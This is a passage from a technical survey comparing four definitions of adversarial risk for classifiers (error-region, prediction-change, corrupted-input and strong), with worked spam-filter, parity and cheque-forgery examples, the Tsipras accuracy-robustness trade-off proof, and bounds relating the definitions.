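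In both games the correct answer is fixed before the adversary acts. Wang and colleagues mention the practical case of a network that diagnoses disease from medical images made noisy by imperfect equipment. The noise changes the image but not the patient's disease, so the clean image's label is still correct.

Robust optimisation, the other source, looks for decisions that do well under the worst conditions within a stated range. Mądry and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2017. As Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, present the method, training looks for the classifier h that minimises

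average over training examples (x, y) of [the largest value of loss(h(x'), y) for any x' in the ball around x]

Here y is the data set's label for x, and the loss measures how far the output is from y. The adversary can now choose any point in a ball. According to a 2018 paper by Diochnos and colleagues, this gives it exponentially more ways to corrupt an input than the earlier work allowed.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, its largest value in the ball is 1 exactly when some x' in the ball has h(x') ≠ y. Averaging this maximum over the training set therefore gives the CI risk on that set. This loss changes in jumps, which leaves an algorithm no gradient to follow, so developers replace it with a smooth one. Adversarial training then alternates between searching the ball around each example for a point with high loss against y and adjusting the network to lower the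 loss at that point.

### One label for the whole ball

Neither step needs the label of x', whereas the error-region definition would need a label for every candidate point in the search. Wang and colleagues chose the corrupted-input definition over prediction change for their measure of overall performance because prediction change doesn't measure whether the predictions are correct. The robust accuracy that many benchmarks report is 1 − CI risk.

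The convenience comes from extending each example's label to the whole ball around it. Gourdeau describes a learning method by Montasser and colleagues that replaces every labelled example with all the points in its ball, each given the label of the centre. In the spam problem, with a budget of one word, the spam email 111 becomes four spam examples, 111, 110, 101 and 011. The last two are legitimate under the true rule. The legitimate email 011 becomes four legitimate examples, one of which is 111. The strings 111 and 011 now each have both labels, so no filter can fit them.

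A classifier can therefore reach zero CI risk only if the balls around points of different classes do not overlap. Photographs of boats and dogs meet this condition when the pixel changes are small.

The definition also works with noisy labels, when no function c exists. Gourdeau gives the formula for this case, in which the data consist of pairs (x, y) and y may vary for the same x:

CI risk at budget r = Pr over (x, y) of [some x' in the ball of radius r around x has h(x') ≠ y]

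Suppose again that one recipient in ten disagrees with the majority about each email, and that the filter follows the majority rule. At budget 0, its CI risk is 10%. At a budget of one word, the filter gives both answers within the ball around each of six of the eight strings, so an attack on any of these succeeds whichever answer the recipient considers correct. Around the other two, 000 and 001, the filter always answers "legitimate" and is wrong only for the one recipient in ten who disagrees. The risk is 6/8 + 2/8 × 0.1, or 77.5%, compared with 75% without noise.

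### The forged cheque

The choice of reference matters most when the perturbation changes the true label. Suppose a forger adds a stroke to a handwritten 1 on a cheque, turning it into a 7. Then c(x) = 1 and c(x') = 7. If the classifier classified the original correctly, the four definitions apply to its possible outputs on the altered digit as follows.

| Output for x' | ER | PC | CI | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
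| 1 | attack succeeds | attack fails | attack fails | attack fails |
| 7 | attack fails | attack succeeds | attack succeeds | attack fails |
| 4 | attack succeeds | attack succeeds | attack succeeds | attack succeeds |

The right answer is 1 under CI and 7 under ER. CI is appropriate for recovering what someone sent, and ER for describing what is there. A bank should pay the amount its customer ordered, and the forger's stroke did not change that order. A system that reads 7 describes the paper accurately but causes the wrong payment. An investigator who catalogues altered cheques needs a record of what the paper now shows, so reading 1 would be a mistake there.

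If an added stroke makes a 1 identical to an honest 7, no classifier can answer 1 for the forged digit and 7 for the honest one. A bank that reads only the digit has this problem, and a high CI risk correctly reflects it. The bank's remedy is to use more of the cheque, such as the amount in words, which the added stroke doesn't change. CI is less suited to judging the digit reader itself, whose job may be only to transcribe, since it is arguably unreasonable to expect the answer 1 when the input is a 7.

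*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018), loosely motivated by a cheque forger, takes the bank's view. It sets the cost of an attack at the squared difference between the original digit and the digit read, so reading a 1 as a 7 costs 36 and reading it as a 2 costs 1. The two definitions agree on many attacks on cheques. In *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020), bank software read an altered cheque for $401 as $701, which is an error under both definitions if the cheque still visibly shows $401.

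### A correct classifier with a risk of 1

Gourdeau and colleagues use parity functions to show that a classifier can have high CI risk even if it is always correct. A parity function labels a string of bits by whether the number of 1s among certain relevant bits is odd or even, so flipping any one relevant bit changes the label. If h equals c, every x therefore has a neighbour x' with h(x') = c(x') ≠ c(x). With a budget of one bit, h then has a CI risk of 1 and an ER risk of 0, whatever the distribution of the strings.

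On uniformly random strings, a classifier that always answers "even" has a CI risk of only 1/2, as Gourdeau notes. No classifier can do better. For any relevant bit, we can pair each string with the one that differs from it only in that bit. The two strings have different true labels, and each lies in the other's ball. A string is therefore safe only if h gives its own true label to both strings in the pair. This can't hold for both strings, so at least one in every pair is vulnerable.

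An adversary who may flip a relevant bit or leave it alone can hide the original parity completely, so the constant classifier recovers that parity as well as any other classifier. It is useless, however, for computing the parity of the string it is given. The correct classifier's CI risk of 1 is therefore informative about how well it recovers the original parity, but misleading about how well it computes the parity of the given string. In their 2019 paper, Diochnos and colleagues note more generally that the lowest achievable CI risk can be large even when some classifier is perfect.

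Parity is an extreme case, but the spam problem behaves similarly. If an email is spam exactly when it contains all of k listed words, and all strings are equally likely, Gourdeau's calculation gives the correct filter a CI risk of (k + 1)/2ᵏ at a budget of one word. The filter that labels everything legitimate has a risk of 1/2ᵏ. With two words the risks are 3/4 and 1/4, and with ten they are about 1.1% and 0.1%. The correct filter always has the higher risk, though the difference is small when few emails lie near the class boundary. Once the budget is large enough for the adversary to turn any string into any other, a constant classifier always has the lowest CI risk.

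### A proof that accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier may have to give up accuracy to gain robustness, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses an artificial problem with two equally likely labels, +1 and −1. Each input has d + 1 features. The first, x₁, equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features equals ηy plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

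With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the first feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01. The average has mean 0.03y, which is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. A very accurate classifier must therefore rely on the weak features.

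The adversary may change every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06 here and far too little to turn x₁ from 1 into −1. But subtracting 2ηy from each weak feature moves its mean from ηy to −ηy, which gives the weak features the distribution they would have if the label were −y. A classifier that averages the weak features is then right only about 0.1% of the time.

The theorem covers every classifier. If the standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, and the adversary can change each feature by at least 2η, then

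robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × δ

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy has δ = 0.01, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. At 96% standard accuracy the limit is 76%, and at 95% standard accuracy it is 95%. A classifier that uses only x₁ reaches this 95% limit as long as the budget is below 1.

The proof follows one attack, the shift of all the weak features by 2η. Let A be the classifier's error rate on unperturbed points where x₁ agrees with the label, and B its error rate where x₁ disagrees. The standard error is then

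pA + (1 − p)B ≤ δ

Now consider a point where x₁ = y. After the shift, its weak features indicate −y while x₁ still indicates y. It is statistically identical to an unperturbed point with label −y whose first feature disagrees with that label. The classifier answers y on such a point only when it would make an error there, which happens at rate B. By the same reasoning, a point where x₁ = −y comes to resemble a point with label −y whose first feature agrees, and the classifier answers y at rate A. The accuracy under this attack is therefore

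pB + (1 − p)A

Multiplying the standard error by p/(1 − p) gives pB + p²A/(1 − p). Since p is at least 1/2, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so this expression is at least the accuracy under attack. The expression is also at most p/(1 − p) × δ, which proves the bound. In the numerical case, a classifier with A = 0 and B = 0.2 would reach 19% accuracy against this attack by following x₁ on a fifth of the points where it conflicts with the weak features.

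### Which label is right after the attack

In the proof, an answer on the perturbed point is correct if it equals y, the label that came with the original point. The theorem depends on this corrupted-input condition because the attack usually changes which label is most probable.

If one treats x' as an ordinary draw from the data, the weak features give odds with a natural logarithm of 2η times their sum. With η = 3/√d, this logarithm averages 18 in favour of −y after the attack, or odds of about 66 million to one. The first feature can reduce these odds by at most a factor of 19, to about 3.5 million to one. Individual perturbed points vary, but y is still the more probable label for only about 0.6% of them.

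If c is the Bayes rule, which assigns each input its most probable label, a classifier that answers −y on these points is correct, so the attack fails under the error-region definition. The Bayes-optimal classifier has an ER risk of 0, even though its robust accuracy measured against y is below 1%. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that this classifier is not robust in their sense. The conflict between robustness and accuracy also disappears under the strong definition.

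This does not make the theorem an artefact, because the calculation assumes that nobody has tampered with x'. If an adversary instead shifts the weak features of half the inputs, chosen at random, those features contain no information about y. The most probable original label is then the one that x₁ indicates, which is right 95% of the time. Anyone who has to recover y under such an attack does well to ignore the weak features and accept the lower standard accuracy. The theorem therefore establishes a real trade-off between standard accuracy and robustness for the bank's task of recovering what was sent, but it does not show that accurate classifiers mislabel the points that the adversary creates.

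Tsipras and colleagues also found a trade-off in trained image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, ordinary training gave 92.20% standard accuracy and 0.08% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gave 86.54% and 57.79%. They used the original labels here too, but they expect changes this small not to alter what people see in an image. The error-region definition would then give nearly the same figures, so using the original labels does not explain this trade-off. In another experiment, they changed CIFAR-10 images by up to 0.125 per pixel, about eight times as much, and noted that changes of this size could alter an image's true class, which would make training against them impossible.

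## The strong definition

Under the strong definition, an attack on x succeeds only if the output on the perturbed point x' differs from the true labels of both points, so that h(x') ≠ c(x) and h(x') ≠ c(x'). The target region for x is the overlap of the error region E and the corrupted-input region W(x):

S(x) = E ∩ W(x) = {z : h(z) ≠ c(z) and h(z) ≠ c(x)}

strong risk at budget r = Pr[some x' in the ball of radius r around x lies in S(x)]

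strong robustness distance = expected value of d(x, S(x))

With two classes, the classifier's output at x' can differ from both c(x) and c(x') only if c(x') = c(x). An attack therefore succeeds exactly when the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged and the classifier is wrong at x'.

The three-word spam filter errs only on 110, a spam email that it labels legitimate. That label is wrong for the two spam strings, 110 and 111, but correct for the six legitimate ones. The strong risk is therefore 1/8 at budget 0 and 1/4 at every larger budget. The robustness distance is infinite because no attack on a legitimate email succeeds at any distance.

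Diochnos and colleagues chose the word "strong" because the definition guarantees more about the perturbed point. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2016) uses "strong-robust" differently. There, it describes a classifier that almost always gives two inputs the same label when they are close and share a label according to the source of correct labels. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) calls a learning algorithm "strongly robust" if its classifiers have low corrupted-input risk, and "barely robust" if they withstand attack on only a small share of the data.

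### The definition it came from

Wang, Gao and Qi had already proposed that an adversarial perturbation must not change the true label. They started from prediction change and added the condition that an oracle, their term for the source of correct labels, gives x and x' the same label. In some security problems the oracle is a program. They cite an attack that altered malicious PDF files until a classifier labelled them benign, while a virtual machine that ran each file still detected it as malicious. Their formula does not require the classifier to be right about x, so read literally it also counts a perturbation that corrects a wrong prediction as an attack.

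*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* compares the classifier h with a base classifier g, which for images would be human vision. A perturbation within the budget is adversarial if h(x) = g(x), g(x') = g(x) and h(x') ≠ g(x). The first condition excludes points that h already gets wrong, because standard risk counts those. The second excludes perturbations that change the true label, since a classifier should not have to repeat a label that no longer applies. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem that the second condition avoids. If an adversary may replace an input with a genuine instance of another class, any good classifier must give the new label, and robust classification becomes ill-defined.

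Suggala and colleagues then define adversarial risk as a difference:

expected value over x of [the largest value of error(x') − error(x) for any x' in the ball with g(x') = g(x)]

Here error(z) is 1 if h(z) ≠ g(x) and 0 otherwise. If h is wrong at x, the largest possible difference is 0, which the adversary gets by leaving x unchanged. If h is right at x, the largest difference is 1 if a successful attack exists and 0 otherwise. The result is the share of points that h labels correctly but an adversary can attack successfully.

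Now suppose that g is the ground truth c and there are two classes. Strong risk counts the same points, plus every point that h mislabels, because x' = x already succeeds there. It follows that

Suggala's adversarial risk at budget r = strong risk at budget r − μ

For the three-word filter at a budget of one word, this is 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. Only the string 111 contributes, and deleting "claim" from it produces an error.

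The equation can fail with three or more classes. Suppose a classifier correctly labels x as a cat, and an adversary then perturbs the image.

| What x' shows | Output for x' | Strong | Suggala's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | "dog" | attack succeeds | attack succeeds |
| Dog | "dog" | attack fails | attack fails |
| Dog | "cat" | attack fails | attack fails |
| Dog | "truck" | attack succeeds | attack fails |

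Suggala and colleagues analyse only two classes and consider the extension to more classes straightforward. But if the extension keeps the condition g(x') = g(x), it excludes the case in the last row. The strong definition handles this case better, because "truck" is wrong whether the task is to recover the original label or to describe the altered image. With several classes, strong risk minus μ exceeds Suggala's risk by the share of correctly classified points that an adversary can attack only by changing the true label.

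### Accuracy without a conflict

Suggala and colleagues wanted to explain results such as the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, in which high standard accuracy forces low robust accuracy. They found these results hard to square with human vision, which seems to be both accurate and robust. They studied the classifiers that minimise

standard risk + λ × adversarial risk

where λ ≥ 0 sets the weight on robustness. Their first theorem states that if g is Bayes-optimal, every classifier that minimises this sum is Bayes-optimal too, whatever the value of λ.

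The proof starts from the base classifier, whose adversarial risk is 0 because it never disagrees with itself and the adversary may not change its label. Its standard risk is also the lowest possible. A classifier that departs from the Bayes rule on a positive share of the data has a higher standard risk, and its adversarial risk cannot be below 0, so the sum of its two risks is larger. The theorem assumes that both labels are equally probable only on a negligible share of points. A similar result holds for logistic loss, a smooth training loss, if the probability of the more probable label always exceeds that of the other by at least some fixed amount.

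The lack of conflict thus follows almost directly from the choice of reference, as it does under the error-region definition. The theorem also depends on g being Bayes-optimal. If g is not, the first term favours the Bayes rule, the second favours g, and λ determines the compromise.

Suggala and colleagues next drop the condition g(x') = g(x), which gives the corrupted-input condition with the standard error subtracted. The conclusion then requires a margin condition, namely that the label-change rate τ of some Bayes rule is 0 at the chosen budget. It requires the same condition when they replace g(x) with the sampled label y. With λ = 1, that version is the usual adversarial training objective, so even the older definition creates no conflict under the margin condition.

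If no Bayes rule meets the margin condition, the minimisers are not Bayes-optimal once λ is large enough. Let p be the smallest label-change rate of any Bayes rule. At the points where a Bayes rule's label changes within the budget, the rule is right at least half the time before the attack, and the attack can make it wrong. Its adversarial risk is therefore at least p/2, and its sum is at least λp/2. A constant classifier has an adversarial risk of 0 and a sum of at most 1, so it has a smaller sum than any Bayes rule whenever λ > 2/p.

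In the spam problem, the constant classifier starts to outperform the perfect one at a much smaller λ. At a budget of one word, the perfect filter has a sum of 3λ/4 under the older definition, and the filter that labels everything legitimate has a sum of 1/4, so the second filter does better once λ exceeds 1/3. Under Suggala's definition, the perfect filter's sum is 0 for every λ.

Suggala and colleagues tested the margin condition on artificial data. The inputs lie in two squares with sides of 2, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). With probability 0.7, a point has the label 1 if it is in the right-hand square and −1 if it is in the left-hand square. The best rule gives each square its more probable label and has a standard risk of 0.3. The squares are 2 apart, so if the boundary runs midway between them, no change of up to 1 per coordinate moves a point across it.

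They drew 100,000 training examples and minimised the older objective over linear classifiers. With a budget ε of up to 1, the standard risk stayed at 0.3. With a larger budget, the risk could be higher when λ was large, but the classifier remained Bayes-optimal when λ was small. λ matters at ε = 2, for example, because half the points lie within reach of the boundary. The Bayes rule classifies 70% of those points correctly, so its objective value is 0.3 + 0.35λ. A constant classifier has a value of 0.5, which is lower once λ exceeds about 0.57.

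It is less clear whether real image data meet the margin condition. Suggala and colleagues cite user studies by Sharif and colleagues that suggest CIFAR-10 fails it for changes of 0.1 per pixel, which is more than experiments usually allow. Suggala and colleagues leave the question open for changes of the usual size.

### How large the conflict is under the corrupted-input risk

Most recent work on the conflict retains the corrupted-input risk. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a case where both optimal classifiers have simple formulas. The two classes are Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, where μ is now a vector rather than the standard risk, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Let π be the share of the positive class and q = ln[(1 − π)/π]. For a budget ε smaller than ‖μ‖,

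- the Bayes-optimal classifier answers +1 when x·μ > q/2
- the classifier with the lowest corrupted-input risk answers +1 when x·μ(1 − ε/‖μ‖) > q/2

If the classes are equally common, q = 0 and the two rules are the same. Otherwise the robust rule shifts its boundary towards the rarer class. Suppose ‖μ‖ = 2, ε = 1 and 10% of inputs are positive. Changing from the Bayes rule to the robust rule lowers the corrupted-input risk from 8.7% to 7.0% but raises the standard risk from 1.2% to 1.9%. If c is the Bayes rule, the Bayes rule has a strong risk of 0, and the robust rule is wrong in the strip between the two boundaries.

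The shape of the Gaussian clouds can also create a conflict between robustness and standard accuracy. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training can leave the standard error above its minimum, even with unlimited data. This does not happen when the line between the class centres is a principal axis of the noise.

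Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, separate the two sources of the cost. Let the excess standard risk be the amount by which a classifier's standard risk exceeds the Bayes risk, the lowest possible. They prove for two classes that

½(excess standard risk + PC risk) ≤ CI risk − Bayes risk ≤ excess standard risk + PC risk

When the more probable label switches in a narrow region, a classifier can either ignore the switch, which adds ordinary errors, or follow it, which adds a boundary and raises the PC risk. Some of this added risk is therefore unavoidable in the worst case, even for someone who knows the data distribution exactly. It shrinks in proportion to the budget r in sufficiently regular problems, and more slowly, as a fractional power of r, in rougher ones. Zhang and colleagues also find budgets at which any method that learns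 ordinary classification at the best possible rate must learn robust classification more slowly than necessary. The strong definition does not penalize a classifier for following a true switch.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) measures the conflict by the distance between the boundary of the Bayes rule and that of the classifier with the lowest corrupted-input risk. For sufficiently regular data and a completely flexible classifier, this distance is at most proportional to ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it may have corners. An earlier bound of ε^(1/(d+2)) was almost useless when the dimension d was high.

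Morris and colleagues contrast this result with earlier conflicts, which they attribute to classifiers that are too simple. But a more flexible classifier would not remove the conflict in Tsipras's problem, because that bound covers every classifier. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues assume continuous densities, whereas Tsipras's first feature takes only two values. Even when the boundary shifts only slightly, the loss may not be small at the budgets used in practice, because the bounds contain constants that depend on the data.

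*Robust Alignment* (2026) tries to ease the conflict during training by defining adversarial risk separately for misclassified samples, samples near the model's decision boundary, and all other samples. It perturbs the boundary samples only moderately. Its experiments indicate that the strength of these perturbations hardly affects final robustness, and that moderate perturbations improve accuracy on unperturbed data.

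### Why adversarial training is still needed

Suggala and colleagues argue that ordinary training is not sufficient for robustness, even if the most accurate classifier is robust. Their theorem concerns the exact optimum over all possible classifiers, which no one can reach with finite data, and a classifier with nearly optimal accuracy can still have very poor robustness.

The clearest example has two Gaussian classes that differ only in their first k features. The other d − k features are noise. A linear classifier uses the right weights on the first k features but also gives each of the others a weight of size 1/√(d − k). For the class separation used in the proof, its standard risk is about 2.3%, compared with 1.4% for the Bayes rule. An adversary can push every irrelevant feature slightly toward the wrong class, and the small effects add up. With 10,000 irrelevant features, changing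 each by about 0.1, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, gives an adversarial risk of at least 95%. The Bayes rule ignores these features, so the true label never changes and the attacks count under the strong definition.

Restricting the classifier can have the same effect. In another example, all d features are equally informative, but the classifier may use only half of them. An adversary lowers those features and raises the others by the same amount, which reverses the classifier's answer without changing the Bayes rule's. By the theorem, the adversarial risk is above 0.95. Under the paper's own definition, the risk cannot exceed about 0.87, the share of inputs on which the classifier and the Bayes rule agree, but the attack can succeed on nearly all of those inputs.

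Even perfect standard accuracy does not guarantee robustness if several Bayes-optimal classifiers exist. Suppose the irrelevant features are always 0 in the data. Their weights then have no effect on predictions, so gradient descent leaves them at their random initial values. An adversary can change the classifier's predictions by making those features nonzero. This classifier has the same standard risk as a robust one, so Suggala and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is needed to choose between them.

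They do not give a training algorithm for their new risk. They suggest querying the base classifier directly or replacing it with a model trained on plentiful data from a related domain. A substitute that is not Bayes-optimal would bring back the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Their experiments use the older risk. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, a larger λ reduced the adversarial error but increased the standard error. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar trade-off on the same data set.

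### Changes of label that the classifier ignores

The condition that removes the conflict also leaves some errors uncounted. With two classes, a perturbation that changes the true label never counts as a successful attack, because any output matches either the old label or the new one. A classifier that keeps predicting the old label therefore incurs no penalty. With more classes, an output that matches neither label does count, but a classifier that repeats the old label still incurs no penalty.

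The filter that labels everything legitimate has a strong risk of 1/4 at every budget, equal to its standard risk, and an adversarial risk of 0 under Suggala's definition. The fault shows up in its accuracy only because the data contain spam. Suppose the data contained only the six legitimate strings, all equally likely. The filter would then have perfect accuracy and a strong risk of 0 at every budget. But a spammer could turn four of the six strings into spam by adding one word, and the filter would let all four through, so its error-region risk at a budget of one word would be 2/3.

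## Which definition is strictest, and when all four agree

For a given classifier, the largest possible gap between two of the definitions depends on its standard risk μ and on the label-change rate τ, the share of points whose true label the adversary can change within the budget.

### Eight cases for two classes

With two classes, the outcome of a perturbation from x to x' depends on whether the classifier h labels x correctly and on which labels change.

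| Is h right at x? | What changes between x and x' | Definitions under which the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only the prediction | ER, PC, CI, strong |
| Yes | Only the true label | ER |
| Yes | Both | PC, CI |
| Yes | Neither | None |
| No | Only the prediction | PC |
| No | Only the true label | CI |
| No | Both | ER, PC |
| No | Neither | ER, CI, strong |

Substituting the labels into the four conditions gives each row. Suppose h correctly labels x "legitimate", and changing x to x' changes both the prediction and the true label to "spam". The new prediction h(x') differs from both h(x) and c(x), so the attack succeeds under PC and CI. It equals c(x'), so the attack fails under ER and the strong definition. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* warns that a successful CI attack need not produce a misclassified input.

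With two classes, the ER entries follow one rule. If h is right at x, changing only the predicted label or only the true label makes it wrong, while changing both leaves it right. If h is wrong at x, the outcomes are reversed. The rule fails with three or more classes because the prediction can then differ from both the old and new true labels.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) name two of these cases in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. If h is right at x, they call x' a sensitivity-based adversarial example when only the prediction changes, and an invariance-based one when only the true label changes. Their formal definition of a sensitivity-based example requires only that the prediction change, so it would also cover cases where the true label changes too. They exclude those cases by assuming that permitted perturbations preserve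 the true label.

The table describes single perturbations, but adversarial risk depends on whether any x' in the ball succeeds. The adversary may leave x unchanged, so every mislabelled point is vulnerable at any budget under ER, CI and the strong definition. Under PC, such a point is vulnerable only if the adversary can change the prediction.

If a classifier may decline to answer, declining is an error on an untouched input but a good response to a tampered one. Garg and colleagues therefore give the case x' = x, where the adversary leaves the input unchanged, its own winning condition. Without it, the adversarial risk could be lower than the standard risk. PC risk can be lower than the standard risk even for classifiers that always answer.

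### Inequalities that always hold

The following inequalities hold for any number of classes. Those without a named source are deductions made here from the definitions.

**Strong risk ≤ ER risk, and strong risk ≤ CI risk.** The strong condition is that x' satisfies both the ER and CI conditions, so a point that is vulnerable under the strong definition is also vulnerable under the ER and CI definitions.

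**PC risk ≤ CI risk ≤ PC risk + μ.** PC and CI can differ only at points that h mislabels. All of these points are vulnerable under CI, but they are vulnerable under PC only if a permitted perturbation can change the prediction. The CI risk therefore exceeds the PC risk by exactly the share of points that are mislabelled and whose prediction no permitted perturbation can change. This share lies between 0 and μ.

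The second result comes from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), which splits the CI risk into μ and a "boundary error", the share of points that are correctly labelled but that an adversary can attack. This share cannot exceed the PC risk, which also includes mislabelled points near the boundary.

Zhang and colleagues built a training method, TRADES, on this split. Its objective combines a loss that compares the output at x with the label of x and a penalty on the largest mismatch between the outputs at x and at any x' in the ball. The penalty uses no label, so it also penalises changes that would correct a mistake. TRADES thus minimises a smooth substitute for the sum of μ and the PC risk, and the CI risk never exceeds that sum. An entry based on TRADES won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about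 2,000 submissions.

**Neither ER risk nor CI risk is always larger.** Gourdeau and colleagues and Diochnos and colleagues (2019) both call the two incomparable. For example, at a budget of one word, the perfect spam filter has an ER risk of 0 and a CI risk of 3/4, while the always-legitimate filter has an ER risk of 3/4 and a CI risk of 1/4.

The same filters show that PC risk can be higher or lower than either ER risk or strong risk. The perfect filter has a PC risk of 3/4 and a strong risk of 0, while the always-legitimate filter has a PC risk of 0 and a strong risk of 1/4. Together with the inequalities above, this means the highest of the four risks is always ER or CI, and the lowest is always PC or strong, allowing for ties.

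**Any two of ER, CI and strong risk differ by at most τ.** For a share 1 − τ of the points, the true label is the same throughout the ball, so c(x') = c(x) for every x' in it. The three conditions then coincide, and each of these points is vulnerable under all three definitions or none. The risks can therefore differ only on the remaining share τ of the points.

**Any two of the four risks differ by at most μ + τ.** If h is right at x and the true label is constant on the ball around x, then h(x), c(x) and c(x') are the same label for every x' in the ball, so the four definitions agree at x. At most a fraction μ + τ of points violate either assumption.

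The last bound cannot be improved in general. For the always-legitimate filter on the six legitimate strings, μ = 0 and τ = 2/3 at a budget of one word. The ER risk is 2/3 and the PC risk is 0, so they differ by exactly μ + τ.

### When the definitions agree

Setting μ or τ to zero gives the conditions for exact agreement at a given budget.

| Condition | Definitions that must agree |
|---|---|
| μ = 0 | PC and CI |
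| τ = 0 | ER, CI and strong |
| μ = 0 and τ = 0 | All four |

Diochnos and colleagues (2018) state the same conditions in words. They call the assumption that nearby points share a true label "truth proximity", which amounts to τ = 0 at the chosen budget. PC needs both truth proximity and initial correctness to match ER, while CI needs only truth proximity.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the earlier data, where "winner" and "prize" always appear together, the true label depends only on "prize" and the filter's output only on "winner". Adding or deleting "prize" changes the true label, so τ = 1 at a budget of one word. Adding or deleting "winner" changes the filter's output but not the true label, which counts as a successful attack under every definition. All four risks are therefore 1, so equal risks are not evidence of truth proximity.

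The filter has no risk on test inputs (μ = 0) but an ER risk of 1. It is an exception to what Diochnos and colleagues write in their 2019 paper, that a classifier with no risk on test inputs also has no ER risk because it will still label every perturbed point correctly. Their inference requires h to equal c at every point the adversary can reach, but μ = 0 ensures this only for inputs that occur in the data.

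#### How plausible truth proximity is

The label-change rate τ is the CI risk of the ground truth itself, and Gourdeau and colleagues expect it to be positive in most cases. If overlapping balls connect data points of different classes, truth proximity must fail somewhere.

A smaller budget can restore truth proximity, since τ can only fall as the balls shrink. Tramèr and colleagues describe the drawback. For each x there is a smallest perturbation that changes its true class. A budget below that size avoids the change, but leaves out larger perturbations that preserve the class and might still fool the classifier. A larger budget includes these perturbations, but also some that change the true class.

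Their example is a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 19, and random noise can change it by the same distance while leaving the bird in place. Any Euclidean distance budget that allows the noise therefore also allows the pineapple.

A better distance would solve the problem if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as classifying the images. With it and one labelled example of each class, a program could classify any image correctly by finding the nearest example.

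#### Agreement of the robustness distances

The robustness distance has no fixed budget, so the condition τ = 0 does not apply to it directly. Suppose h is right at x. If the nearest point where the prediction changes is closer to x than the nearest point where the true label changes, the smallest successful perturbation is the same under all four definitions. If the true label changes closer to x, an ER attack succeeds at that shorter distance, while PC and CI attacks must reach a point where the prediction changes. A strong attack must go at least as far as a CI attack.

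For example, the three-word filter correctly passes 010. Adding "winner" makes the message spam, but the filter still passes it, so this is an ER success at a distance of one word. Changing the prediction takes two words. At 011, adding "winner" changes both the true label and the prediction, so the distance to each change is one word. The filter is still correct after this perturbation, so it is not an ER success, and the nearest mislabelled string is two words away.

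### Testing the claim of near-equivalence

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues remark that PC, ER and CI nearly coincide in practice. The bound μ + τ limits how much the risks under these definitions can differ, and it also covers the strong definition. If a classifier is 95% accurate and τ is 1%, no two of its four risks differ by more than 6 percentage points.

The claim is even safer in their own experiments, which exclude images that the classifier initially gets wrong, so the definitions can differ only where the true label changes.

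The CIFAR-10 results of Tsipras and colleagues, taken at face value, show the effect of μ. The last column follows from the inequality PC risk ≤ CI risk ≤ PC risk + μ. A difference of 6 points hardly matters if the risk is 95%, but it does matter if the risk is 10%.

| Training | μ | CI risk | Possible PC risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.80% | 99.92% | 92.12% to 99.92% |
| Adversarial | 13.46% | 42.21% | 28.75% to 42.21% |

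Almost every image is vulnerable under both PC and CI for the ordinary network. For the adversarially trained network, up to about a third of the CI risk could be stable errors, which PC doesn't count. Adversarial training lowered the CI risk and raised μ, so the two definitions may differ most for the networks whose robustness is most worth measuring. Two robust networks with similar CI risks could rank in the opposite order under PC.

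The value of τ is harder to check without labels for the perturbed points. Diochnos and colleagues (2019) consider truth proximity realistic for images and voice recordings when perturbations are small enough. The size limit matters because people in a study by Tramèr and colleagues often read handwritten digits differently after changes within a budget used to certify robustness.

A theorem about one definition cannot be assumed to hold for another just because the two nearly agree in experiments. For a classifier that never errs, the PC and CI risks exceed the ER and strong risks by exactly τ, which can be close to 1 when the budget is large.

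### Two meanings of "strictest"

A definition can be strict about what counts as a successful attack or about what counts as a robust classifier. The strong definition is stricter about attacks than ER or CI, hence its name. Garg and colleagues likewise call the condition proposed by Suggala and colleagues "another stronger definition".

A stricter definition of a successful attack is more lenient with the classifier because it counts fewer attacks. A low strong risk therefore rules out fewer kinds of attack than an equally low ER or CI risk, which makes it a weaker guarantee. A high strong risk is more informative than an equally high ER or CI risk. If a theorem shows that a classifier's strong risk is at least 90%, its ER and CI risks are also at least 90%, and its PC risk is at least 90% − μ. If a theorem instead shows that the ER risk is at least 90%, the strong risk is only guaranteed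 to be at least 90% − τ, which may be zero.

The strong definition does not always give the lowest of the four risks, however, because PC ignores stable errors.

To compare how much the definitions require of the classifier, consider what h must output for x to be safe.

| Definition | Required output at every x' in the ball |
|---|---|
| ER | c(x') |
| PC | h(x) |
| CI | c(x) |
| Strong | c(x) or c(x') |

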